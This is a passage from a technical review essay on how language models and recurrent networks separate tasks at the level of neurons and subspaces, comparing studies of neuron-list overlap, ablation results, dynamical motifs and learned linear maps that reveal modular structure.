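| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
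| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because it has the most tasks, which supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19 points and the average overlap about 11%. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related. For example, four kinds of arithmetic problem appear once in symbols and once in words.

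Language is the most clearly separate domain. Ablating the neurons for a language task hardly affected the other domains, and ablating the neurons for other domains lowered performance on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part harms only one skill and damage to another part harms only another. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points wasn't statistically significant. Ablating neurons for tasks in other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points.

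The size of the drops also depends on the replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating neurons for formal reasoning lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with values from the alternative input, but by only 8.0 points with average values and 6.2 with zeros. Values from the alternative input remove information about the right answer and also push the model towards a wrong one. Changing the neurons on these lists can clearly lead to wrong answers, but the model can often answer correctly without them. With all three replacements, ablating neurons for one domain lowered scores more on other tasks in that domain than on tasks in other domains.

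Even within a domain, most of the neurons on two lists are different. A Jaccard overlap of 12.9% between lists of equal length means that each list contains about 23% of the other's neurons. Across domains, the figure is about 6%. Noise in the scores could make related tasks look more separate than they are. Measuring the overlap between two lists for the *same* task, each made from half of the pairs, would help show how much, but Han and colleagues don't report this comparison.

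They also tested whether the overlaps could be used to recover the four domains. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks based only on the overlaps, setting the number of groups to four themselves, and compared the groups with the domains. The *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a random one, was 0.78. So the domains describe the main divisions well, but not perfectly.

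### Whether the prompts explain the pattern

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words and formats, so the neurons used for them might overlap even if the model weren't using the same kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by applying their method to GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and can't do most of the tasks. GPT-2 Small got both versions right in 77% of the pairs in the language domain, but in 3–9% of the pairs in the other domains. In those other domains, it usually preferred the same answer to both versions, so it did worse than guessing.

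GPT-2 had 2.7 times as much overlap within domains as across them, but most of this came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The division between the three kinds of reasoning therefore isn't an automatic result of the datasets or the scoring method, which should have produced it in GPT-2 as well.

They also measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence meanings using a separate language model. Clustering the tasks by these measures gave adjusted Rand indices between 0.04 and 0.39, well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. But this extra overlap was much smaller with the sentence-meaning measure (0.14 standard deviations) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47). A better measure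 of meaning might reduce it further.

These controls don't rule out that some of the overlap comes from a shared prompt template. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which the model sees two solved examples and must answer a third. Three of the social tasks use a similar one. A capable model might solve all ten partly by copying the label of whichever example is more similar to the new case, a method that isn't specific to physical reasoning. The GPT-2 results can't rule this out, because a model that fails the tasks may not be using the examples at all. Rewriting some of the physical tasks without examples, and some language tasks with them, would show how much of the overlap comes from the template.

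### A general principle of intelligent systems?

Han and colleagues suggest that separate modules may be a general principle of how intelligent systems organize themselves. Brains and language models develop in very different ways, yet both seem to separate the same kinds of thinking. The researchers compare this to wings, which evolved independently in birds and bats.

The results count against one explanation of why brains have modules. Active neurons use energy, so a brain might use less by activating a different small group for each kind of task. A transformer's training includes no penalty for active neurons, so a system can evidently develop this kind of separation without needing to save energy.

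The broader conclusion is less secure because language models don't develop independently of human brains. They learn from text that people wrote, and people may write about feelings, falling objects and sums in different places and ways. The models could have picked up the division from that text. The prompt controls don't address this, since they concern the test questions and not the training data. All six models are also transformers trained in broadly similar ways, so they are closer to one example than to six. The researchers chose the domains to match brain networks, but they acknowledge that many of the individual tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner.

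Han and colleagues suggest that modules arise because they prevent different calculations from interfering with each other. They note that simple recurrent networks trained on several tasks can also develop separate groups of neurons, which partly supports this. But they don't test whether more modular language models perform better. Of the six models they studied, OLMo-2-32B had the highest ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them (5.9), yet it passed the fewest tasks. Qwen2.5-72B passed every task and had a ratio of 4.1. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and OLMo's ratio covers fewer tasks, but these results don't suggest that models with more separate modules are more capable.

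Tasks can also be compared by their circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that can do a task with the rest of the model ablated. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and five concerned its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for form tasks had little in common with those for use tasks, but they also had little in common with each other. The brain's language network, by contrast, responds in much the same way to grammar and word meaning.

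However, a circuit for one form task was better at other form tasks than at reasoning or recall. Hanna and colleagues therefore found that the circuits differed by type of task in what they could do, but not in which components they contained. This is weaker evidence for a single language module than the neuron overlaps provide, though the two studies aren't directly comparable because Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single component. The safest conclusion is that large transformers trained on human text tend to use different neurons for these four kinds of task. We don't yet know whether other intelligent systems would do the same.

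### How much overlap to expect by chance

Even the 3% overlap between domains is far more than chance would produce. Suppose two lists each contain a random fraction p of the neurons. A given neuron is on both lists with probability p², and on at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove a more general version for lists of different lengths. They use it to test whether two species live in the same places more often than chance would predict.

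The table compares chance with Han and colleagues' results at several cut-offs.

| Neurons on each list | Expected by chance | Same domain | Different domains | Different domains ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 60 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 9 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 4 |

Tasks in different domains share fewer neurons than tasks in the same domain, but at every cut-off they still share more than random lists would. The formula slightly underestimates chance overlap because it assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list, but high-scoring neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. Even if all of them came from the same third of the network, the expected overlap at the 0.1% cut-off would be only about 0.15%.

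The separation also depends on looking only at the highest-scoring neurons. With 5% of the neurons on each list, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Similarly, in Qwen2.5-32B, ablating 5% of the neurons lowered performance on tasks in other domains by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for ablating 0.1%.

Chance matters even more when researchers keep a large share of the neurons. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, wanted to run language models on small devices by loading only the most useful neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer by total activity:

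sₙ = Σₜ |aₙ(t)|

where aₙ(t) is neuron n's activation on token t. In Llama-3.2-3B, they kept the most active 40% for each of three tasks: question answering, summarization and translation. They report an overlap of 24–26% between tasks and conclude that each task recruits its own specialized neurons.

Kabakibo and colleagues don't define overlap, and the meaning of their result depends on the definition. If they used Jaccard overlap, the result is what chance would produce, since two random lists that each contain 40% of the layer's neurons would have an overlap of 0.4 / (2 − 0.4) = 25%. If they divided the number of shared neurons by the length of one list, chance would give 40%, so the tasks would share fewer neurons than expected. If they divided by all the neurons in the layer, chance would give 16%, so the tasks would share many more neurons than expected.

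The 24–26% figure is harder to interpret alongside another of their results. When they took the top 40% of neurons for each task, they found an overlap of 68–72% between pairs of tasks and about 60% across all three, which they present as evidence of a core of neurons that every task uses. They don't explain why one comparison gave about 70% and the other about 25%. They may have divided by different totals, because 60% of a list that contains 40% of the layer is 24% of the layer. If so, the low figure would be further evidence of a common core rather than of specialization. The 68–72% figure is well above chance whether they used Jaccard overlap or divided by the size of one list.

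Llama-3.2-3B got 11.6% of answers exactly right on a question-answering test after loading the neurons chosen by activity, compared with 0.3% after loading random neurons. Both runs used the same system for choosing which neurons to compute. However, the neurons chosen by activity may not be specific to question answering. Testing that would require loading the neurons chosen for translation and seeing whether the model answered questions any worse.

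### Neurons that every task seems to need

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for neurons that matter for seven tasks at once. Three tasks tested Chinese, US and Swiss law. The others were mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. They scored units in the attention heads as well as MLP neurons, using

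Aᵢ = hᵢ × ∂P/∂hᵢ

where hᵢ is the unit's activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. This estimates how much P would fall if the unit's activation were zero. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring 0.5% of units and counted how many were on all seven lists.

| Model | Units on each list | On all seven lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
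| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |

Seven random lists would almost certainly have no unit in common. In the two Qwen models, setting the units on any one list to zero reduced accuracy to almost nothing on nearly every task. But when Onami and colleagues first removed the common units from each list, zeroing the remaining units harmed mainly that list's own task. The common units in Qwen3-8B, about 6% of each list, therefore seem to cause most of the damage to other tasks.

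These common units may have little to do with reasoning. On the physical reasoning test, which has two options per question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% normally and 0% after the researchers zeroed the units on that task's list. A model that had lost only its knowledge of physics should still get about half right by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers. Zeroing units makes this more likely because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, activations are rarely zero in normal use, so the change can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to what the units do. Zeroing the same number of random units caused far less damage, so the chosen units matter, but perhaps for producing coherent text rather than for any particular skill.

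No unit was on all seven of GPT-OSS-20B's lists, so the model seems to be an exception. But a single unusual task is enough to produce this result, and the model's list for physical reasoning had almost nothing in common with the others. Some of its other lists overlapped, including those for law, mathematics and medicine. The lists may also be unreliable, because the model's score on the physical reasoning test rose from 11% to 23% after the researchers zeroed the supposedly important units, and to 39% after they zeroed random ones instead.

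If the 1,305 units in each list are 0.5% of the total, Onami and colleagues scored only about 261,000 units in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with nearly a million in the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many separate MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. The low total suggests that the researchers left out most of the neurons in those MLPs, so the result is weak evidence that the model has no general-purpose neurons.

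Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, found a different pattern in two models that accept images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models answered questions about images, read text in them, wrote captions and judged whether a caption matched. The researchers listed the top 1% of neurons for each task and sorted the neurons by how many lists they were on. All four tasks used the same 12,000 images, so differences between the images couldn't explain differences between the lists.

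Most of the neurons were on only one list. Masking the neurons on all four lists had little effect in Qwen2.5-VL, reducing performance by 1–5%, depending on the task. Masking the neurons shared only by the question-answering and caption-matching lists reduced question-answering performance by 26%, while masking the same number of random neurons reduced it by 1%. For every task, the group of shared neurons whose masking reduced performance most included neurons from the question-answering list. The groups differ in size, though, so these figures don't show how much each neuron matters.

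Wang and colleagues also found that neuron sharing depends on the examples in a task. The shared neurons that mattered most for captioning images were also used for answering questions and reading text. When they covered the text in the images, the neurons shared only by captioning and question answering became the most important. The model apparently uses its reading neurons for captioning only when the image contains text. The overlap between two tasks can therefore change with the dataset, even if the instructions and the model stay the same.

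### Why the choice of score matters

The studies disagree about general-purpose neurons partly because they rank neurons differently. In this invented example, three neurons have the following activations on the two halves of a minimal pair. For simplicity, both causal scores use the same gradient.

| Neuron | Activation, original | Activation, alternative | Gradient | Activity | Estimated effect of zeroing | Estimated effect of swapping |
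|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 8 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | **3** | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | **2** |

Each method ranks a different neuron first. P ranks first by activity, which Kabakibo and colleagues used, although it has no effect on this answer. Q ranks first by the estimated effect of zeroing, which Onami and colleagues used. Q contributes to the answer but does the same thing on both inputs, as a neuron that helps the model write fluent English might. R ranks first by the estimated effect of swapping, which Han and colleagues used, and is the only neuron that helps the model choose between the two answers.

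If P is very active on almost any text, it will be on every list that ranks neurons by activity. If every answer depends on Q, it will be on every list that estimates the effect of zeroing. We should therefore expect these two methods to find a larger common core than minimal pairs do, even in the same model. That makes Han and colleagues' method better for finding what distinguishes tasks, but worse for finding everything that a task depends on.

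The ranking that Wang and colleagues used also excludes many general-purpose neurons. They identified the attention heads that matter most for a task, then measured how much each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer fell when they disrupted those heads. A neuron scores zero if disrupting the heads doesn't change its contribution. This may partly explain why disabling the neurons on all four of their lists did so little damage.

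They also compared their ranking with rankings by activity. Masking the top 1% of neurons by average activity reduced performance by 9% in LLaVA and 12% in Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over the four tasks. Masking the top 1% by their ranking reduced it by 18% and 22%, while masking random neurons reduced it by only 1–2%. Activity therefore helps identify which neurons matter for performance, but less accurately than their ranking does.

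In Llama-3.1-8B, Onami and colleagues found a large common core of neurons, whereas *Weight Patching* found almost none across its instruction-following tasks. The two studies used different tasks as well as different scoring methods, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference. Applying both methods to the same tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

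## Separating tasks that use the same neurons

Researchers test whether two tasks that use the same neurons are separable by removing the combination of activations that one task depends on, leaving the other's in place, and checking which task the network then performs worse. This is easiest in a small *recurrent neural network* (RNN), which receives its input over many time steps and whose hidden units feed back into one another. Neuroscientists train RNNs on simplified versions of the tasks they give to monkeys, so they know what each task requires and can measure accuracy after any change.

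### One network, many tasks

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on an earlier experiment in which other neuroscientists trained a single RNN on 20 related tasks. In most of them, the network receives stimuli that each have a direction on a circle, and outputs a direction. In the Anti task, it responds in the opposite direction to the stimulus. In DM1 (DM is short for decision-making), it receives two stimuli and responds in the direction of the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay, so the network has to hold information in memory. Each task has its own *rule input*, which indicates which task the network should perform.

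Leaving out random noise, the network updates its units at each time step by

hₜ₊₁ = 0.8hₜ + 0.2f(Whₜ + Uuₜ + b)

where hₜ is the list of the units' activations, uₜ is the input, and W, U and b are learned. The function f acts on each unit separately, as σ does on each neuron in an MLP layer.

The earlier experiment introduced a simple measure of how specialized each unit is. The *task variance*, TVᵢ(A), is how much the activation of unit i varies between different stimuli in task A. The *fractional task variance* (FTV) compares two tasks:

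FTVᵢ(A, B) = [TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)] / [TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)]

A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B has an FTV of 0.8.

In the main network, the units formed clusters, each made up of units whose activity varied in the same few tasks. When the researchers silenced a cluster, performance fell mainly on those tasks. The clusters matched processes shared across tasks more than whole tasks. For example, one cluster served both the ordinary decision tasks and the versions with a delay.

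The researchers then trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the choice of activation function, f, had the most effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units, whose activations are never negative and have no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh units, which range from −1 to 1, or with a version of tanh that can't go below zero, had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method allowed. In tanh networks, most units varied to a similar degree in both tasks of a pair, much like the cells with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex.

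### Patterns of activity that tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues wanted to know why silencing a cluster impairs performance on some tasks but not others. They trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for *dynamical motifs*, recurring patterns of activity over time that each carry out one kind of computation.

To find these motifs, they held the input constant and searched for *fixed points*, states that the update leaves unchanged, so that h = f(Wh + Uu + b). Nearby activity settles onto some fixed points, which is useful for memory, and moves away from others in one direction or another, which is useful for making a choice.

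In the MemoryPro task, the network has to remember a stimulus's direction after the stimulus disappears and then respond in that direction. The trained network had a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. During the delay, the network's activity stayed at one place on the ring. When it was time to respond, the ring rotated so that it affected the output. MemoryAnti is the same task except that the correct response is the opposite direction. A network trained on both tasks used the same ring for both, and the rule input determined which side of the ring a stimulus led to.

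To check that two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task's to the other's in steps of 5% and found the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly from one memory task to the other. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place partway through. Smooth movement is good evidence of a shared motif, but a jump doesn't rule one out, since changing the input along another path might have avoided the jump.

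The method also works only for motifs that have fixed points. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested measures that don't need fixed points. They trained networks on some, all or none of the parts of a combined task. Only a measure that compared how activity moves over time, rather than just the shape of its path, ranked the networks' similarity in the expected order.

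Motifs explain the effects of silencing a cluster. Silencing the units that were most active during delayed responses stopped the ring from rotating towards the output, which impaired performance on tasks with a delayed response. It hardly affected how the network processed the stimulus earlier in those tasks.

Driscoll and colleagues found the same shared motifs in networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, so the sharing is not just a result of limited room. Unlike features in superposition, these tasks share a group of units because they require the same computation.

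Tanh networks grouped the tasks much as the other networks did, even though their units formed no clear clusters. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the clusters existed but were "not aligned to unit axes".

### How every unit can serve both tasks

A version of the earlier two-neuron example shows what this means. Task A depends on a number a, and task B on a number b. The network does one task at a time, so b is 0 during task A and a is 0 during task B. It could give each number its own unit, or it could mix them:

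h₁ = a − b, h₂ = a + b

This is the separate version rotated by 45° and stretched slightly.

| | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in task A when a = 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Activations in task B when b = 2 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 |
| FTV of each unit | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed version, both units vary equally in both tasks. Setting the first unit to zero turns both rows into (0, 2), so the network can no longer distinguish the two cases.

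The tasks are still separable. Subtracting the average of the two activations from both units removes a. This turns (2, 2) into (0, 0) but leaves (−2, 2) unchanged, because the average of −2 and 2 is zero. Task A then fails and task B is unaffected, even though both tasks use both units.

The example also suggests why the activation function matters. The mixed version needs an activation of −2, which a softplus unit can't have. If no activation is negative, two patterns of activity are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both. Driscoll and colleagues argue that networks with such units therefore tend to use separate units for different motifs. A unit could represent negative values as drops below a high baseline, but their training penalized high activity. This may not be the whole explanation, because the earlier experiment found few clusters even with the version of tanh that can't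 go below zero.

A rotation isn't always enough. Suppose instead that h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b. The direction for a is (1, 0) and the direction for b is (1, 1), which are 45° apart. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation can put these directions on separate axes. A more general linear map can, since a = h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂.

### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these possibilities into a test. They look for a matrix Q that rearranges a network's activations into three blocks:

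Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block is for task A, the second for task B, and the third holds everything else. Q can be one of three kinds of map. A *permutation* only reorders the units, so it can separate the tasks if they use different units. A *rotation* can also combine units, but it preserves lengths and angles. An *invertible linear map* can also stretch and skew the activations, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches them. Every permutation counts as a rotation here, and every rotation as an invertible linear map.

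For the RNNs, they train Q together with two simple linear readouts, f_A and f_B, by minimizing

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg

Here y_A and y_B are the correct answers, L_task measures each readout's errors, and L_reg keeps Q within the permitted kind of map. The loss rewards each block for containing what its own task needs but doesn't penalize it for also containing what the other task needs, so a low loss doesn't prove that the tasks are separate.

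The proof has to come from ablation. At every time step, Saha and colleagues convert the activations into blocks, set one block to zero, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. They are looking for a double dissociation, in which ablating each block harms only its own task. They measure this with a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger side effect)

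For each block, the intended drop is the loss of accuracy on that block's own task, and the side effect is the loss on the other task.

They also trained ten tanh networks on a task with noisy evidence about motion and colour, where a signal indicates which of the two to judge. The table gives average accuracy after ablating each block of a linear map.

| Ablated block | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
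|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. The index for these averages is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. For comparison, a perfect separation that reduced the network to guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, would score only about 0.37.

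Neither a permutation nor a rotation separated motion from colour in these networks, whatever the size of the blocks. Ablating the third block reduced accuracy on both judgements by about 15 points, so the two also depend on something in common.

### Results in the multitask networks

Saha and colleagues applied the same test to networks trained on 11 of the cognitive tasks. They mainly compared Anti and DM1, which require different computations.

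| | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units with an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 74% | 30% |
| Index when dividing the units by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, choosing units by FTV was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh network it failed completely, because ablating the 30% of units that looked specialized did too much damage to the other task. A permutation trained to find a better way to divide the units reached only 0.08. How much a unit varies during a task is therefore an unreliable guide to what depends on it. Rankings by activity in language models are unreliable in the same way.

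A rotation revealed a separation that no division of the units had shown, and a linear map revealed more. The tanh network was still less cleanly divided than the softplus network, so the type of unit affects how cleanly the modules separate as well as whether they line up with single units. The search for Q is imperfect, because in the softplus network the linear map it found scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map should score at least as high as the best rotation.

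### Whether the map creates the separation

A linear map of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so training might be able to split almost any activity into two blocks, whether or not the network uses them separately.

Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks. They replaced each trained map with 100 random ones that stretched the activations by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index fell from 0.261 to 0.0009. This is a weak test, since a random map is unlikely to find the right directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers, which gave an index of 0.010. That shows training doesn't find separations in noise, but it doesn't show what training would do with two real tasks that share a computation.

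Two other pairs of cognitive tasks are a better test of that question. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, which needs the same comparison plus memory. The other was DM1 and a version where the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in the softplus network or 0.002 in the tanh network.

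I find this the most convincing control, because the network performed all of these tasks with over 95% accuracy and the map had the same freedom as before. The map couldn't separate the related tasks even though each has its own rule input. This is also evidence against a simpler explanation of the main result, that ablating a block just removes the network's information about which task to do.

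The index can miss a one-way separation, though. Removing the memory component might harm only the version of DM1 with a delay, while removing the comparison component harms both versions. The index would then be zero, as it would if the tasks were inseparable. A low score therefore means only that the method found no double dissociation, and the two tasks may still work differently.

Networks trained on economic choices show a similar contrast between related and unrelated tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) analyzed 20 networks that had each learned five tasks. While the networks received the rule input, activity for four of the tasks occupied largely overlapping subspaces. Activity for the fifth task, which presented information in sequence and needed working memory, occupied a subspace nearly perpendicular to these. The paper compared activity rather than the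 effects of ablation, but its results also suggest that the degree of separation between tasks depends on what they require.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in pretrained vision and language models. These models had no pair of tasks to supply correct answers, so the researchers trained Q on sets of related examples. For images, they redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 images. Two images could then share either content or style without sharing both.

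The loss for the content block, for an image x, is

L_content = −log[exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ)]

Here x⁺ is the same scene in another style, the xⱼ are the other images in the comparison, s is the similarity of two images within the content block, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the two versions of the scene become more similar to each other than to the other images. The style block has a corresponding loss, in which x⁺ is a different scene in the same style.

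For sentences, the researchers used 3,900 pairs of paraphrases. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write sentences with the same grammatical structure but a different meaning.

They then searched each block for an example's nearest neighbours. Each test image had 99 others with the same style and 99 with the same content. The style ratio below is the number of style matches among an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block, divided by the number in the content block. The content ratio counts content matches instead, and divides the number in the content block by the number in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The language scores compare how often each block's nearest neighbour is the right sentence, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means a complete advantage.

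| Kind of map | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Syntax score, Pythia-410M | Meaning score, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Swin-Base is an image-recognition transformer. Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family, an older design, showed little separation with any kind of map. The paper's text attributes the language results to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption attributes them to Pythia-410M. The caption is probably right, because the appendix lists the same numbers under Pythia-410M. The separate figures for GPT-2 XL also show almost no separation with a permutation and strong separation with a linear map.

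The controls were similar to those for the RNNs. With randomly shuffled labels, the style and content ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was, because the exact content determines the digit. In a further check against human brain scans, which were not used to train the maps, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in higher areas that recognize objects.

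These results are weaker evidence than those from the RNNs. The paper's abstract describes the subspaces as dissociating under ablation, but the vision and language experiments measured retrieval, not the effect of ablation on behaviour. They show that the activations contain separable information about syntax and meaning, but they don't test whether the model uses it separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests are the natural next step.

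In their own motion and colour networks, an older method found one direction that predicted the motion evidence well and another that predicted the colour evidence well, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A model can therefore contain information in a direction without depending on that direction. This is a greater concern when the map has more freedom. Some of the maps for images stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so they could rely on differences that are tiny in the original activations.

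The failure of permutations in these models is also weak evidence about MLP neurons. Saha and colleagues used the output of the penultimate layer, averaged over tokens for language models. In a transformer, this would normally be the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so there was little reason to expect syntax and meaning to line up with them. Another problem is that the paraphrases often share words, as the researchers point out, so the meaning block may partly track vocabulary.

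### How a task subspace differs from a feature

A task subspace is a set of directions that together contain enough information to do a task, and it may include many features, each of which is a single direction. In the motion and colour networks, subspaces of about 15 dimensions, out of 256, were enough for nearly the full effect.

Finding a task subspace doesn't identify the features in it. Rotating the directions within z_A doesn't change the loss if the readout adjusts its weights to compensate, so training doesn't favor one set of directions inside the block over another. The subspace also depends on which tasks are compared, so the block that separates Anti from DM1 may differ from the one that separates Anti from another task.

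Task subspaces can nevertheless help explain why two tasks share neurons. In the earlier six-neuron example, tasks C and D had no feature in common but overlapped at neuron 3. A linear map can separate them as long as their features point along different lines. Tasks A and B both used feature f₂, and if both depend on it, no map can remove it from one task and leave it for the other. A clear double dissociation is therefore evidence that most of what the tasks depend on is different, even if they use the same neurons. Failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a separation that exists.

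Superposition limits how many features a linear map can separate at once. In the earlier case of three features that share a plane, a map can put the first two in separate blocks. The third feature's direction is the negative sum of the other two, so it is then spread across both blocks, and ablating either one damages it. Two tasks could therefore be separable from each other but not from a third.

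### Reusing separate parts in new tasks

If networks build tasks from separable parts, they should be able to learn a new combination of familiar parts quickly. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by training networks on every task except MemoryAnti. They then froze everything the networks had learned and trained only the weights from a new rule input, one weight per unit. Training these weights was enough for the networks to learn MemoryAnti.

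Networks trained first on only two tasks, one requiring an opposite response and the other requiring memory, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks trained first on all 14. Networks whose earlier tasks included memory but no opposite responses learned it more slowly and less reliably. They reused the memory motif but had to develop a new one for processing the stimulus. Two other tasks, which involved judging whether two stimuli matched and had motifs of their own, were also harder to learn this way than by training the whole network.

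Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built the separation into the network instead. Their network has a separate set of weights for each stage of a task, such as remembering a direction or responding in the opposite one. A second system works out which stage the task has reached and combines the weights accordingly:

W = Σ_z p(z)U_zV_zᵀ

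Here p(z) is the estimated probability that the task is in stage z, and U_zV_zᵀ is that stage's contribution to the connections between units.

After learning three related tasks, this network reached about 83% accuracy on MemoryAnti within 40 trials, with its RNN weights frozen. Three other methods, which could adjust the whole model, reached 53% to 64% after 512 trials. This network had an advantage in the comparison, because the earlier tasks already contained every stage of MemoryAnti. The result also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such reusable parts. But the parts didn't need separate units, because each stage's weights can connect any of the network's units to any other.

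## The dispute over single neurons and learned features

In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, a learned map separated tasks that no division of the single units could. This gives only limited reason to start from learned directions, because the networks were small and the matching tests on language models didn't examine MLP neurons. In 2026 several research groups argued that the MLP neurons of large language models are clear enough to study directly, and others disagreed. If most neurons have one role, two tasks that depend on the same neuron usually depend on it for the same thing, so a list of shared neurons is much more informative than it would be if many neurons had several roles.

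### Why researchers moved away from neurons

In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation but not a natural unit for people trying to understand it. A rater scored the model's neurons on a 14-point rubric. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started similarly found that year that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

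*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared neurons with SAE features in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers noted that training an SAE on the residual stream would be pointless if its features only copied neurons in earlier layers. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, then compared 100 of each more formally. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, and the features were significantly more interpretable on average.

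These studies judged a neuron mainly by the text that activates it, although Bricken and colleagues also rated whether the neuron's effect on the output fitted the explanation. Many later comparisons relied on automated scores. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), such scores are a large part of why the field prefers learned features. But a high score isn't good evidence that the model uses a feature, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from transformers with random weights.

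### Circuits made of neurons

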